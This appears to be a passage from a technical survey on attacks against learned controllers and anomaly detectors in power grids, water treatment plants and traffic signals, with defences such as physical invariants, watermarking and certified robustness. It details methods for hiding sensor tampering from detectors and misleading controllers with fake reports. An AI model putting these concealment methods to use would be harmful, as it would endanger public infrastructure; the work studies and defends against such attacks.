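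The controller can check the estimate against its own generation orders, which the attacker has not altered. The false estimate implies that bus 1 produces 0.1 less than ordered, so this check would expose the attack. But a careful attacker can choose $c$ so that the estimated generation matches the orders and the discrepancy appears as a change in customers' demand, for which the controller has no orders to compare.

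It is hard to judge from the work of 2026 how much damage such attacks would do to a realistic learned dispatcher. Xiao and Weng, Razzaque and Hira, and Islam and colleagues measure how far the readings or the estimate move, but do not model what a controller does next. Haider and colleagues come closest, with a learning program that reads the state estimate and the alarm results while under attack. But that program relabels sensors, so a mistake weakens the grid's defences instead of overloading a line.

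Zhang and colleagues trained policies in simulated environments to react less sharply to small changes in their input. Such training might weaken attacks that exploit the tolerance of the residual test, but it offers less protection against an injection of the form $Hc$, which can be any size without changing the residual.

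## Water treatment plants: hiding an attack from a learned anomaly detector

The residual test works in a power grid because engineers can write down an equation for every reading. A water treatment plant doses chemicals, flushes its filters and switches pumps on and off, and few operators have equations for all these processes. Researchers have therefore trained anomaly detectors on records of normal operation, hoping the models would learn how the readings relate to each other. An attacker who tampers with the plant then has to fool the model too. In the experiments below, only the detector is learned, and the pumps and valves follow ordinary programmed rules.

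### The SWaT testbed

Much of this research uses data from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a testbed at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes a working, scaled-down plant that produces 5 gallons (about 19 litres) of filtered water a minute. The water passes through a raw-water tank, chemical dosing, ultrafiltration with fine membranes, ultraviolet dechlorination, reverse osmosis and a final storage stage. Each of the six stages has its own programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads the sensors and switches the pumps and valves. The PLCs report to a supervisory system in the control room.

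The dataset covers 11 days of continuous operation in December 2015, with a record every second from 25 sensors and 26 actuators (mostly pumps and valves). The plant ran undisturbed for seven days, and the team attacked it on the other four. The paper reports 36 attacks, while the dataset page, iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, reports 41. The attacks lasted from a few minutes to an hour, and 26 of the 36 targeted a single sensor or actuator.

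In one attack, the team shut off the pump that empties the raw-water tank and held the reported level at 700 mm for 12 minutes so that the tank would overflow. In another, they raised the reported level of the ultrafiltration tank to 1,100 mm for seven minutes. Because the reported level was high, the PLC ran the pump while the real level fell below the tank's low mark. A longer attack could have emptied the tank and damaged the pumps.

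### How a reconstruction-based detector works

The usual learned detector is an autoencoder, the kind of network that Xiao and Weng used to generate false grid readings. Here it serves the defender. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, describe the version they attacked. Engineers train the network on normal operation until it can reproduce its own input accurately. At each time step, the running detector feeds the $n$ current readings $x_i$ through the network, obtains reconstructions $\hat{x}_i$, and computes the mean squared error:

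$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

A network that has only been trained on normal readings should reproduce abnormal ones badly, so a large $\varepsilon$ suggests an attack or a fault. The threshold is the value that $\varepsilon$ stayed below for 99.5% of the training data. To avoid an alarm at every brief spike, the detector averages $\varepsilon$ over a time window, such as the last 60 seconds, and compares the average with the threshold. Training needs no examples of attacks, which are hard to collect without damaging a plant.

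In this example with invented numbers, an open pipe joins two tanks, A and B. Three gauges report the level in A, the pressure at the bottom of A and the level in B, each on a scale from 0 (empty) to 1 (full). Normally all three readings rise and fall together, so a network that has to compress them to one number learns to return their average for each gauge. The detector's alarm threshold is 0.002. An attacker shuts the pipe and drains tank A to 0.20.

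| Readings sent to the detector | A level | A pressure | B level | Each reconstruction | Error | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.0003 | no |
| A drained, honest readings | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.020 | yes |
| B replayed from yesterday | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.056 | yes |
| B lowered to match A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | no |
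| All three replayed from yesterday | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.0001 | no |

If the true readings jumped to these values at once, a 60-second window would delay the alarm by about six seconds. An attacker who controls only B's gauge would increase the error by replaying yesterday's value, but can silence the alarm by lowering the reading to 0.20. Operators then see two tanks at 0.20, which happens on ordinary days. An attacker who controls all three gauges can hide the draining completely.

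### Stuxnet and the replay attack

The malware Stuxnet slowed down nuclear centrifuges at a real installation and hid the change with false sensor readings. Erba (2023), in *Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, classes this as a replay attack, which concealed the true state of the system and kept its alarms from going off. Stuxnet involved no learned controller or detector, so it is a precedent for the method of concealment but doesn't show how well that method works against a model trained to notice odd combinations of readings.

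Erba and colleagues tested whether an attack could be hidden from the detector by an attacker who sits between the PLCs and the control room and has already disturbed the plant. The most powerful attacker in their study can read and alter every channel. Some can read every channel but alter only those of one PLC, and others can read and alter only one PLC's channels.

They compared three ways of altering the readings. The replay attack sends readings recorded at the same hour on an earlier day. The iterative attack is white-box, meaning the attacker has a copy of the detector. The attacker finds the reading with the largest reconstruction error, tries other values from that sensor's normal range, and repeats until the total error falls below the threshold. In the two-tank example, the attacker would pick B's gauge. In the learned attack, the attacker knows only that the defender uses some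 kind of deep learning. The attacker records normal traffic, trains a separate autoencoder on it, and passes the abnormal readings through that network, which moves them closer to normal combinations.

The experiments used data from BATADAL, a simulated town water network with 43 channels, and 82 channels from WADI, a water distribution testbed at the same university as SWaT. The table gives the detector's recall, the share of time steps under attack at which it raised an alarm.

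| Concealment | BATADAL (simulation) | WADI (testbed recordings) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Replay, all channels | 0 | 0.07 |
| Iterative, all channels | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Learned, all channels | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Replay, one PLC | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Iterative, one PLC | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Learned, one PLC | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Learned, one PLC and no view of the rest | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Replaying every channel worked as well as any other method and required no knowledge of the detector. Partial replay was less reliable, and its success depended heavily on which channels the attacker controlled. Replaying one PLC's channels on BATADAL cut the detector's recall from 0.60 to 0.36. This result only partly fits Erba and colleagues' conclusion that partial replay fails when the attacker controls less than 95% of the channels. They attribute the failure to conflicts between the replayed readings and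 the unaltered ones.

The learned attack took about 5 milliseconds per time step, fast enough to run live. On WADI, 16 hours of recorded traffic were enough to train it. Erba and colleagues also ran the detector on the physical WADI testbed and repeated five of the recorded manipulations. The detector caught four of the five, but it caught none when they also altered all the readings with either the iterative or the learned method.

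The recall figures in the table are harder to interpret than the results of the live test. At a recall of 0.12, the detector still raises an alarm at about one attacked time step in eight. If those alarms are spread over many attacks, an operator who investigates the first alarm in each may catch most of the attacks.

### Frozen and shuffled readings

An attacker can manage without the second autoencoder. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) replaced a sensor's readings with their long-run average, which an attacker can learn by eavesdropping, without any other knowledge of the plant. They tested this on PASAD, a detector that learns the typical pattern of a single sensor, using recorded levels from SWaT's ultrafiltration tank. PASAD's recall fell from 0.63 to 0.06, even though it makes no physical sense for a tank's level to stay constant while pumps run.

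Another detector mined the training data for rules that link events, such as a valve opening and a change in flow. On BATADAL, constant readings cut its recall from 0.47 to 0.0005, because the rules apply only when an event occurs and constant readings contain none. Only one of the four detectors tested resisted constant readings. It was a classifier that compared the readings of three simulated SWaT sensors with their values 100 time steps later. It still caught 77% when the attacker replayed two of the three sensors, but nothing when the attacker replayed all three.

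*Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2022) systematically tests three ways to hide an attack, each of which breaks a different property of genuine readings. Replaying old readings for only some sensors breaks the consistency between sensors, replaying old readings in shuffled order breaks their continuity over time, and freezing every sensor at its last value changes their usual average and spread. Freezing requires little skill, because many industrial receivers keep using the last value when updates stop arriving, so the attacker only has to block the traffic. None of the six detectors tested on the BATADAL dataset caught all three attacks. Freezing reduced the recall of three autoencoders from 0.63–0.70 to almost zero.

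These failures had gone unnoticed partly because the standard datasets contain few attempts to conceal an attack. SWaT contains none, according to Erba, so a high score on its recorded attacks is no evidence that a detector can catch an attacker who tries to hide.

Erba and Tippenhauer also built a better detector. It combines a linear model of the plant, fitted to data, with an alarm for sensors that vary too little, much like the alarm for an unusually small $J$ in a power grid. On BATADAL it caught nearly all frozen and shuffled readings and 96% of the learned attack, but 61% of the original, unconcealed attacks, about the same as the plain autoencoder. Its recall fell quickly once the attacker replayed 30 or more of the 43 channels, and a complete replay violates none of the properties it checks.

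They left white-box attackers out of that test. Erba expects that a defender can at best delay a white-box attack or limit the damage. *White Box Concealment Attacks against Anomaly Detectors for Cyber Physical Systems* extended such attacks to detectors that do not use neural networks.

### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

Much of the newer work still tests detectors on recorded attacks, which cannot adapt. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that its detector caught a long multi-stage attack in the SWaT recordings after 43.5 seconds, compared with 88.0 and 112.5 seconds for two neural networks. An earlier alarm is useful, but the paper also claims that the detector prevents physical damage, which a recording cannot show. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compares eleven detectors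 on SWaT after contaminating their training data, and leaves stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

*Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) simulates a plant in which the attacker disturbs the process and alters the sensor readings to cancel the visible effect. PASAD raised an alarm soon after the attack began. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations until the total crosses a limit, took much longer and only just crossed its threshold. The attacker's correction was imperfect because the simulation included noise and errors in the attacker's model of the plant. Anand and colleagues' result that a covert attack is undetectable assumes a perfect model. PASAD missed constant readings on SWaT, so a detector that catches a sophisticated attack may still miss a crude one.

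*Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) targets detectors that represent the sensors as a graph. The attacker misleads the detector about one sensor by altering the readings of others that influence it, and needs to know which sensors the graph connects.

### Checking the water balance

Some physical relations are simple enough to write down even in a complicated plant. Engineers call a relation that holds whenever the plant is working properly a physical invariant. The water in a tank gives the clearest one, because inflow minus outflow must equal the change in volume:

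$$s\,(L_{k+1} - L_k) = (q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}})\,\Delta t$$

Here $L_k$ is the level at step $k$, $s$ is the floor area of the tank, $q_{\text{in}}$ and $q_{\text{out}}$ are the flows into and out of it, and $\Delta t$ is the time between readings.

One SWaT attack held the level reading at 700 mm. If the tank had a floor area of 1.5 m², an inflow of 2.4 m³ per hour and no outflow (invented figures), the level would rise by about 27 mm a minute. The constant reading would be wrong by that much after one minute, and after 12 minutes the real level would be 1,020 mm. Unlike the mined rules, the water balance applies whether or not anything is happening, so freezing the readings does not disable the check.

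The attacker can respond by reporting zero inflow. That contradicts the open inlet valve, so the attacker must also report the valve as shut. The false readings then describe an idle tank, which satisfies every rule. In SWaT the level sensor, inflow meter and inlet valve all belong to the first stage, so controlling the link to one PLC would be enough. Invariants that connect different stages are harder to satisfy because the attacker has to control more of the plant.

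As with the thermostat, a slow falsification can stay within the tolerance, because an allowed error of 2 mm a minute adds up to 120 mm in an hour. Comparing readings an hour apart reduces the error an attacker can hide, but the comparison must still allow for flow-meter error, and a 1% error amounts to 16 mm over that time.

*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) tested invariants as a defence for federated learning, in which several participants, here water plants, train a shared model without exchanging their raw data. A dishonest participant can poison the model, so the defence rejects batches of data that break the invariants. Nine invariants for SWaT detected 20 of 35 recorded attacks and 82% of the attack samples, while a set of five detected only about 10% of the samples. The paper also tested three attackers who knew the invariants and adjusted their poisoned data to obey them.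 When the check excluded none of these attackers, it still removed 19–40% of the damage, because obeying the invariants limited the harm they could do. It removed 75–86% when it excluded one attacker and all of the damage when it excluded all three. These figures concern poisoned training data, so they are only indirect evidence about live readings.

### Physical watermarking

A complete replay can satisfy every invariant because the old readings were true when they were recorded. The replayed readings also appear to respond correctly to the controller's commands, since a controller with fixed rules issues yesterday's commands when it receives yesterday's readings.

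Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli addressed this problem in *Secure Control against Replay Attacks* (2009). Their work led to physical watermarking, which adds a small secret random signal to the commands and checks whether its effect appears in the sensor readings. Recorded readings show the effect of an earlier signal, so they do not match the current one.

Suppose that each minute the controller tosses a coin and runs a pump slightly faster ($\omega_k = 1$) or slower ($\omega_k = -1$) than it otherwise would. This raises or lowers the tank by an extra 1 mm. Let $r_k$ be the change in level beyond what the ordinary command should cause. The detector computes

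$$c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \omega_k r_k$$

$c$ should be close to 1 with live readings and close to 0 with replayed ones, because replayed signs agree only by chance. Other disturbances make the two cases harder to distinguish. If they typically move the level by 3 mm a minute, a cut-off halfway between the two values is wrong about one time in 20 after 100 minutes, and less than one time in 1,000 after 400 minutes. A watermark twice as strong reaches that lower error rate in about 130 minutes, but disturbs the plant twice as much.

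By then the 12-minute attack on SWaT would be long over. A watermark this weak suits plants where an attacker needs days to do damage, for example by wearing out machinery. In *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019) show how to choose the signal by formally balancing detection against control performance, even while still learning how the plant responds. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) uses random delays in the feedback as the watermark. The evidence for these designs is mainly mathematics and worked examples.

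Watermarking also works less well against attackers who edit live readings instead of replaying old ones. An attacker who can read the commands and has a good model of the plant can calculate the expected response to the probing signal and add it to the false readings. The learned attack of Erba and colleagues starts from live readings, so it might preserve part of that response by accident. Their experiments did not test this because they assumed a control room that sends no probing signals.

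### Sensors on a separate network

An attacker who cannot reach some of the sensors cannot replay every channel. Erba and Tippenhauer compare this to a public square under video surveillance, where someone who replays old footage from one camera is exposed if other sensors show today's weather. In the two-tank example, suppose the pressure gauge on tank A has its own cable, which the attacker cannot reach. Replaying the other two gauges then produces an error of 0.054, well above the threshold. The attacker can still avoid the alarm by lowering B's reading to 0.20, but must then leave A's low level visible.

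True readings help expose false ones only if the detector compares the two. When Erba and Tippenhauer replayed 4 of BATADAL's 43 channels and left the other 39 unaltered, the recall of the rule-mining detector fell from 0.47 to 0.014. The autoencoders kept about 40% of their original recall even when the attacker replayed 40 channels. Neither experiment involved physically separate sensors.

A second path can also carry a copy of the same reading. SWaT has one network between its sensors and PLCs and another between the PLCs and the control room, and Goh and colleagues launched their attacks on the second. A monitor on the sensor network could compare its copy with the one that reaches the control room, and any persistent difference would reveal tampering between those two points. This check needs no learned model, and the attacker cannot defeat it by making the false readings more realistic.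 It fails if the attacker alters the sensor or the water around it, because both copies are then false.

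## Traffic signals: fake vehicle reports to a learned controller

Some simulated road junctions have a learned controller, whereas in the water treatment experiments only the detector was learned. Much of the controller's telemetry comes from strangers' connected vehicles, which broadcast their position and speed by radio. A roadside computer can use these reports to count the vehicles waiting in each lane. An attacker can report vehicles that do not exist, and a controller that has learned to shorten queues will then give them green time. All the attacks below ran in traffic simulators, although engineers had already tested one of the targeted systems at real junctions.

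### How a learned signal controller works

Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, attacked a controller of a common design. It runs a four-way junction and observes the length of the queue and how long the first vehicle has been waiting in each of eight incoming lanes, which gives 16 numbers. Every ten seconds it chooses one of eight phases, each a set of movements that can have a green light together without conflict. If the new phase differs from the old one, the first three seconds are yellow. The reward is the fall in total queue length and waiting time since the last decision.

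The controller practises in a simulator, and a training program makes a choice more likely when the rewards that follow it are better than expected. A green light now affects the queues minutes later, so training maximises a discounted sum of rewards,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, here 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. After 100,000 training steps, the average wait was 5.3 seconds, compared with 38.9 seconds under a fixed timetable. Saleh and colleagues then froze the policy. It had practised only on true reports, so its training never rewarded it for ignoring one.

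### What four fake vehicles can do

In an invented example, 12 vehicles are waiting on the north road of a junction and 9 on the east road. A simple controller gives the longer reported queue a green light for 30 seconds, which is enough for 12 vehicles. With correct reports, the north road goes first and the 9 vehicles on the east road wait 30 seconds each, or 270 vehicle-seconds. If an attacker adds four fake vehicles to the east road, its reported queue rises to 13 and it gets the green light first. The 12 vehicles on the north road then wait for 360 vehicle-seconds, 90 more than with correct reports.

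At a busy junction, the delay continues after that phase. Suppose six more vehicles arrive on the north road and five on the east road every 30 seconds. The junction can handle 12 vehicles in that time, so 11 arrivals leave little spare capacity. The misdirected green light let only 9 vehicles through, which wasted three places. As a result, three extra vehicles are left waiting in each of the first five phases, and one in each of the next two. The single wrong decision adds 510 vehicle-seconds of waiting in total.

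If the attacker reports the four fake vehicles in every phase, the junction has on average six more vehicles waiting than it otherwise would, which adds 180 vehicle-seconds of waiting per phase for as long as the attack lasts. The real queues soon alternate between 12 and 10, when the fake vehicles change the decision, and 18 and 5, when the north road would get the green light anyway. An attacker who understands this can do the same harm by reporting fake vehicles only in the phases when the queues are 12 and 10.

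### The state-adversarial model

Zhang and colleagues modelled this situation formally. Without an attacker, control is a Markov decision process. In state $s$ the controller takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, the world moves to state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$, and the controller receives a reward $R(s, a, s')$. In the state-adversarial version, an attacker replaces the observation with a false state $\hat{s}$ from an allowed set $B(s)$ around the true one. The controller acts on $\hat{s}$, but the next state and the reward still depend on $s$, which at the junction includes the real queues.

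For a given policy, the expected reward $\tilde{V}(s)$ under the most harmful attacker satisfies

$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s, a, s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\big]$$

The false state appears only inside the policy. The last term includes the value of the next state, so the attacker has to plan ahead, as in Choi and colleagues' analysis of a self-driving car. Zhang and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying this equation to any starting guess converges to the correct $\tilde{V}$, so a defender can in principle calculate the worst case for any given policy. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same situation from the attacker's side, treating a controller under attack as an unattacked controller with a different policy chosen by the attacker.

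In the model, the false state depends only on the true one. An attacker saving a limited number of fake reports for the right moment also has to track how many are left, so the state would need to include that number.

Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating a given one. An ordinary Markov decision process has a deterministic policy that is best in every state. Zhang and colleagues prove that under attack, a random policy sometimes beats every deterministic one, and sometimes no policy is best in every state.

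Choosing at random can reduce the worst-case expected delay at the junction. Suppose the controller receives reports of 12 vehicles on the north road and 13 on the east road, and up to four of the 13 may be fake. Giving the north road the green light adds 30 vehicle-seconds of delay if all 13 are real, while giving it to the east road adds 90 if four are fake. If the controller chooses the north road at random with a probability of three in four, the expected added delay is 22.5 vehicle-seconds in either case, which is lower than the worst case for either fixed choice.

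Zhang and colleagues also limit how much reward an attacker can take away from a policy that normally earns $V(s)$:

$$\max_s \big[V(s) - \tilde{V}(s)\big] \;\le\; \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)$$

$D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, measures how far the false observation shifts the probabilities of the actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant $\alpha$ depends on $\gamma$ and the largest possible reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, $\alpha$ is about 19,800, but the two values can never differ by more than 200, so the bound is informative only if $D_{TV}$ stays below about 0.01 for every allowed falsification. The bound is more useful as a guide for training, because it shows that an attacker can only slightly reduce the value of a policy whose action probabilities hardly change within $B(s)$.

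### An attacker with a view of one approach

Saleh and colleagues gave their attacker little knowledge. The attacker has a compromised vehicle or a transmitter on the northern approach, and knows the current signal phase and the queues and waiting times in that approach's two lanes. The attacker cannot see the other three approaches or the controller's internals, and can only add fake vehicles to the two northern queues, up to a limit of 4, 10 or 20 per lane at each decision.

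The attacker first watches the signal in normal traffic and trains a substitute network to predict its phases from the northern queues and waiting times alone. The substitute was right 79% of the time, compared with 99% for one trained on the full report. At each decision, the attacker uses the substitute to find the additions most likely to change the controller's choice of phase.

Saleh and colleagues tested the attack on a model of a real junction in Cologne, with traffic calibrated to that junction. They compared the attack with two rules adapted from earlier papers and two that need no knowledge of the controller. They ran each with eight random traffic patterns.

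| Attack on the northern approach | Decisions attacked | Average wait, up to 10 fake vehicles per lane | Average wait, up to 20 per lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Substitute network | 77% | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Most sensitive inputs first (earlier rule) | 76% | 15.2 s | 27.7 s |
| Critical moments only (earlier rule) | 4% | 5.2 s | 5.3 s |
| Always report the maximum | 100% | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |
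| Random additions | 100% | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |

An attacker who always reports the longest allowed queue does at least as much harm as one with a trained substitute, because the only possible move is to add vehicles. The substitute is mainly useful for choosing between causing general delay and winning green time, and for attacking somewhat fewer decisions. Knowing the controller's internals also helped little. In a separate comparison with up to ten fake vehicles per lane, a white-box attacker under the same restrictions caused an average wait of 17.0 seconds, compared with 16.4 seconds for an attacker using the substitute. A white-box attacker who could change every number in the report, in either direction, caused an average wait of 56.4 seconds.

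With ten fake vehicles per lane, the average wait on the other three approaches rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds, while the wait on the attacker's approach fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds. The northern approach's share of green time rose from 46% to 66%. The signal also changed phase less often, so the delay did not come from time lost to yellow lights.

The attack at critical moments had no effect, but this is weak evidence that careful timing doesn't help. The timing rule triggers an attack only when the substitute model gives two phases almost equal probability, which rarely happened with this controller. Saleh and colleagues note that the rule would need retuning for each junction.

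The limit on fake vehicles applies to each lane at each decision, so "ten per lane" can mean 20 fake vehicles every ten seconds for as long as the attack lasts. Whether one transmitter could send them depends on how the roadside computer counts vehicles. One false message is enough if a single device reports the total for the approach. If the computer counts vehicles individually, the attacker needs a separate identity for each fake one. Saleh and colleagues do not claim that one authenticated vehicle could pose as many.

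Even with 20 fake vehicles per lane, the average wait stayed below the fixed timetable's 38.9 seconds, so an operator who responded to the attack by switching to that timetable would have made drivers wait longer on average. A better timetable might change that. The controller in the table was among the more vulnerable. When Saleh and colleagues trained five others in the same way, ten fake vehicles per lane raised the average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds. The attack still worked with 20% more or less traffic, but they tested only one junction and no defences.

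### Earlier attacks on signal control

Most earlier attacks needed much more access. According to Saleh and colleagues, Xu and colleagues used the controller's internal weights to calculate changes to its observations. Ren and colleagues falsified the reward signal, and Qu and colleagues needed several colluding vehicles to send false reports.

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, needed only one vehicle to attack I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. I-SIG calculates its signal plans with an optimisation algorithm rather than a learned controller. Engineers had tested it at real junctions in Anthem, Arizona, and Palo Alto, California, where it cut total delay by 26.6%. Chen and colleagues assumed that every message carried a valid signature, but the attacker controlled a genuine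 vehicle's radio and could sign false reports of its position and speed.

I-SIG plans in stages, each giving green lights to half of the junction's movements. The algorithm can plan many stages ahead, but the roadside computers were slow and had to finish within a few seconds, so the developers limited it to two. Each movement then got only one green light per plan, and the algorithm's first priority was to serve every vehicle. A single false report of a vehicle arriving very late could therefore make the system hold a green light for it while other traffic waited. Chen and colleagues tried every possible false arrival on simulated snapshots of traffic, and the most harmful ones increased total delay by 68.1% on average. With five stages, the increase was only 11.5%. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal Control* (2020) reports a later attack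 on the same system that used no knowledge of its internals, and describes the system as still planning two stages.

Another weakness was how I-SIG estimated the number of queuing vehicles without radios, which it based on the position of the farthest stopped vehicle that had one. An attacker could invent a whole queue with one false report of being stopped far back in a lane. When I-SIG planned five stages, this raised delay by about 34% in single snapshots of traffic. Chen and colleagues also repeated the attack at every decision for an hour, using the map of a real junction and traffic counts from their own video of it. Delay rose by 133% to 193%, depending on how many vehicles had radios.

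The repeated attack was so much worse because vehicles that had missed one green light were still waiting when the next false report arrived. Left-turn queues grew until they spilled out of their short lanes and blocked the traffic going straight on. In one run, after this blocking began, about 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally took half a minute. Delays from late-arrival attacks on the two-stage version did not accumulate in this way, because two-stage planning could not postpone serving a vehicle. These attacks raised delay by 66.7% over the hour, about the same as in a single snapshot.

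### Training a policy to resist false observations

Adversarial training worked well for images of handwritten digits, and it seems easy to apply to control by attacking the controller's observations while it learns. Zhang and colleagues tried this on simulated walking robots. The table shows the average reward without an attack and, after the slash, under the strongest of five attacks. The attacker could change each normalised reading by at most 0.05 for the walker and 0.075 for the other robots.

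| Simulated robot | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Two-legged walker | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

The robots barely learned to walk when attacks occurred in half of the training steps. False observations make it harder for a controller to learn which actions work in which situations.

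A smoothness penalty uses the bound in the state-adversarial model instead. If $L(\theta)$ is the ordinary training loss for a policy with parameters $\theta$, training minimises

$$L(\theta) + \kappa \sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the penalty. The controller still learns from true observations, but pays for any sharp change in its actions nearby. Normal performance fell slightly for the walker and improved for the other two robots. The hopper nevertheless lost two-thirds of its reward under the strongest attack.

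Later work returned to adversarial training with better attackers. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trains both the attacker and the controller by reinforcement learning, alternating between the two.

Neither adversarial training nor the penalty by itself guarantees a minimum reward. The penalty applies to states that come up in training, and the robots were tested against only five attacks. For a single decision, Zhang and colleagues can sometimes use mathematical bounds on the network's output to prove that no change within the limit would alter the action. Such a proof covers changes to live observations but would not reveal a backdoor.

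### Certified lower bounds

In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) present certification as a way to escape the cycle of new defences and new attacks. A certificate is a lower bound on the expected reward that holds for any attack within a stated limit.

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) provided the main method, a form of randomised smoothing. The defender adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in every observation before the policy receives it. A false change much smaller than the noise can have only a limited effect, because the noisy observations look much the same with or without it.

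The defender runs the noisy controller many times and counts how often its total reward reaches some level $C$. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, give the resulting guarantee. If the reward reaches $C$ with probability at least $p$ when nobody attacks, then under attack

$$\Pr[\text{reward} \ge C] \;\ge\; \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \tau/\sigma\big), \qquad \tau = \sqrt{\sum_t \lVert \delta_t \rVert_2^2}$$

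where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, $\delta_t$ is the attacker's change to the observation at step $t$, and $\tau$ is the total size of the attack over the whole run. For $p = 0.95$, an attack with $\tau = \sigma$ leaves a guaranteed probability of 74%. At $\tau = 2\sigma$ it is 36%, and at $3\sigma$ only 9%. Combining the results for many levels of $C$ gives a lower bound on the average reward. The guarantee covers attackers who know the policy and adapt to events during the run. Because the defender estimates $p$ from a limited number of runs (10,000 in Wang and colleagues' experiments), it holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

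With more noise, the guarantee covers larger attacks, but the noise also hides the true state from the controller. Wang and colleagues report that the certified reward drops quickly towards zero as $\tau$ grows and is much lower than the reward the same controller earns without noise. Their training method, CAMP, widens the gap between the estimated values of the best and second-best actions, so noise is less likely to reverse the choice. In a simulated pole-balancing task, CAMP doubled the certified reward at one noise level for $\tau$ from 0.2 to 1.0. The improvements were smaller in Atari games, where the observations are images.

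These attacks are small. The pole-balancing task lasts up to 200 steps, so an attacker with $\tau = 1$ who spreads the attack evenly over all 200 steps can change each observation by a total of only 0.07.

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) measures more directly how much added noise reduces performance, in a task where several agents find paths around each other. Adding noise with $\sigma = 0.10$ at run time cut the success rate without an attack to about 65%, however the policy had been trained. The researchers therefore used the certificate to check how smooth the policy was, and deployed the policy without noise, a version the certificate does not cover.

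Li and colleagues improved the certified bound by training controllers to avoid risk. Instead of the average total reward $X$, their training maximises

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta X}\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[X], \qquad \beta < 0$$

which penalises results that vary a lot. In a simulated moon landing, the certified bound generally rose as $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. A machine-repair task shows why. A cautious policy repairs the machine earlier, so a somewhat wrong reading of its wear is less likely to change the decision. An overcautious policy pays for repairs that the machine doesn't need. To derive the bound, Li and colleagues assume that the attacker changes only the first observation, on the grounds that this change affects everything that follows.

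### Why the guarantees do not cover invented vehicles

Saleh and colleagues scale queue lengths so that 40 vehicles count as 1. Ten fake vehicles in each of two lanes change two queue lengths by 0.25 each, a change with a Euclidean norm of 0.35. If the attacker repeats this at all 360 decisions in an hour, $\tau$ is $0.35 \times \sqrt{360}$, or about 6.7. To keep a 95% guarantee from falling below 74%, the defender would need noise with $\sigma = 6.7$, or random errors of around 270 vehicles in every lane. No controller could run a junction with such data. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$, or errors of around four vehicles, is more tolerable, but the same guarantee then covers only four fake vehicles in one lane at a single decision in the hour.

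The defender could instead train the policy on a larger set $B(s)$ that includes the fake vehicles, but some false states would then be identical to true ones. In the example with two roads, real queues of 12 and 9 plus four fake vehicles on the second road produce the same report as real queues of 12 and 13. The right action differs between the two cases, but the controller cannot distinguish them. Randomising the choice reduced the worst expected loss to 22.5 vehicle-seconds for that decision. Further training cannot reduce it because the report lacks the necessary information.

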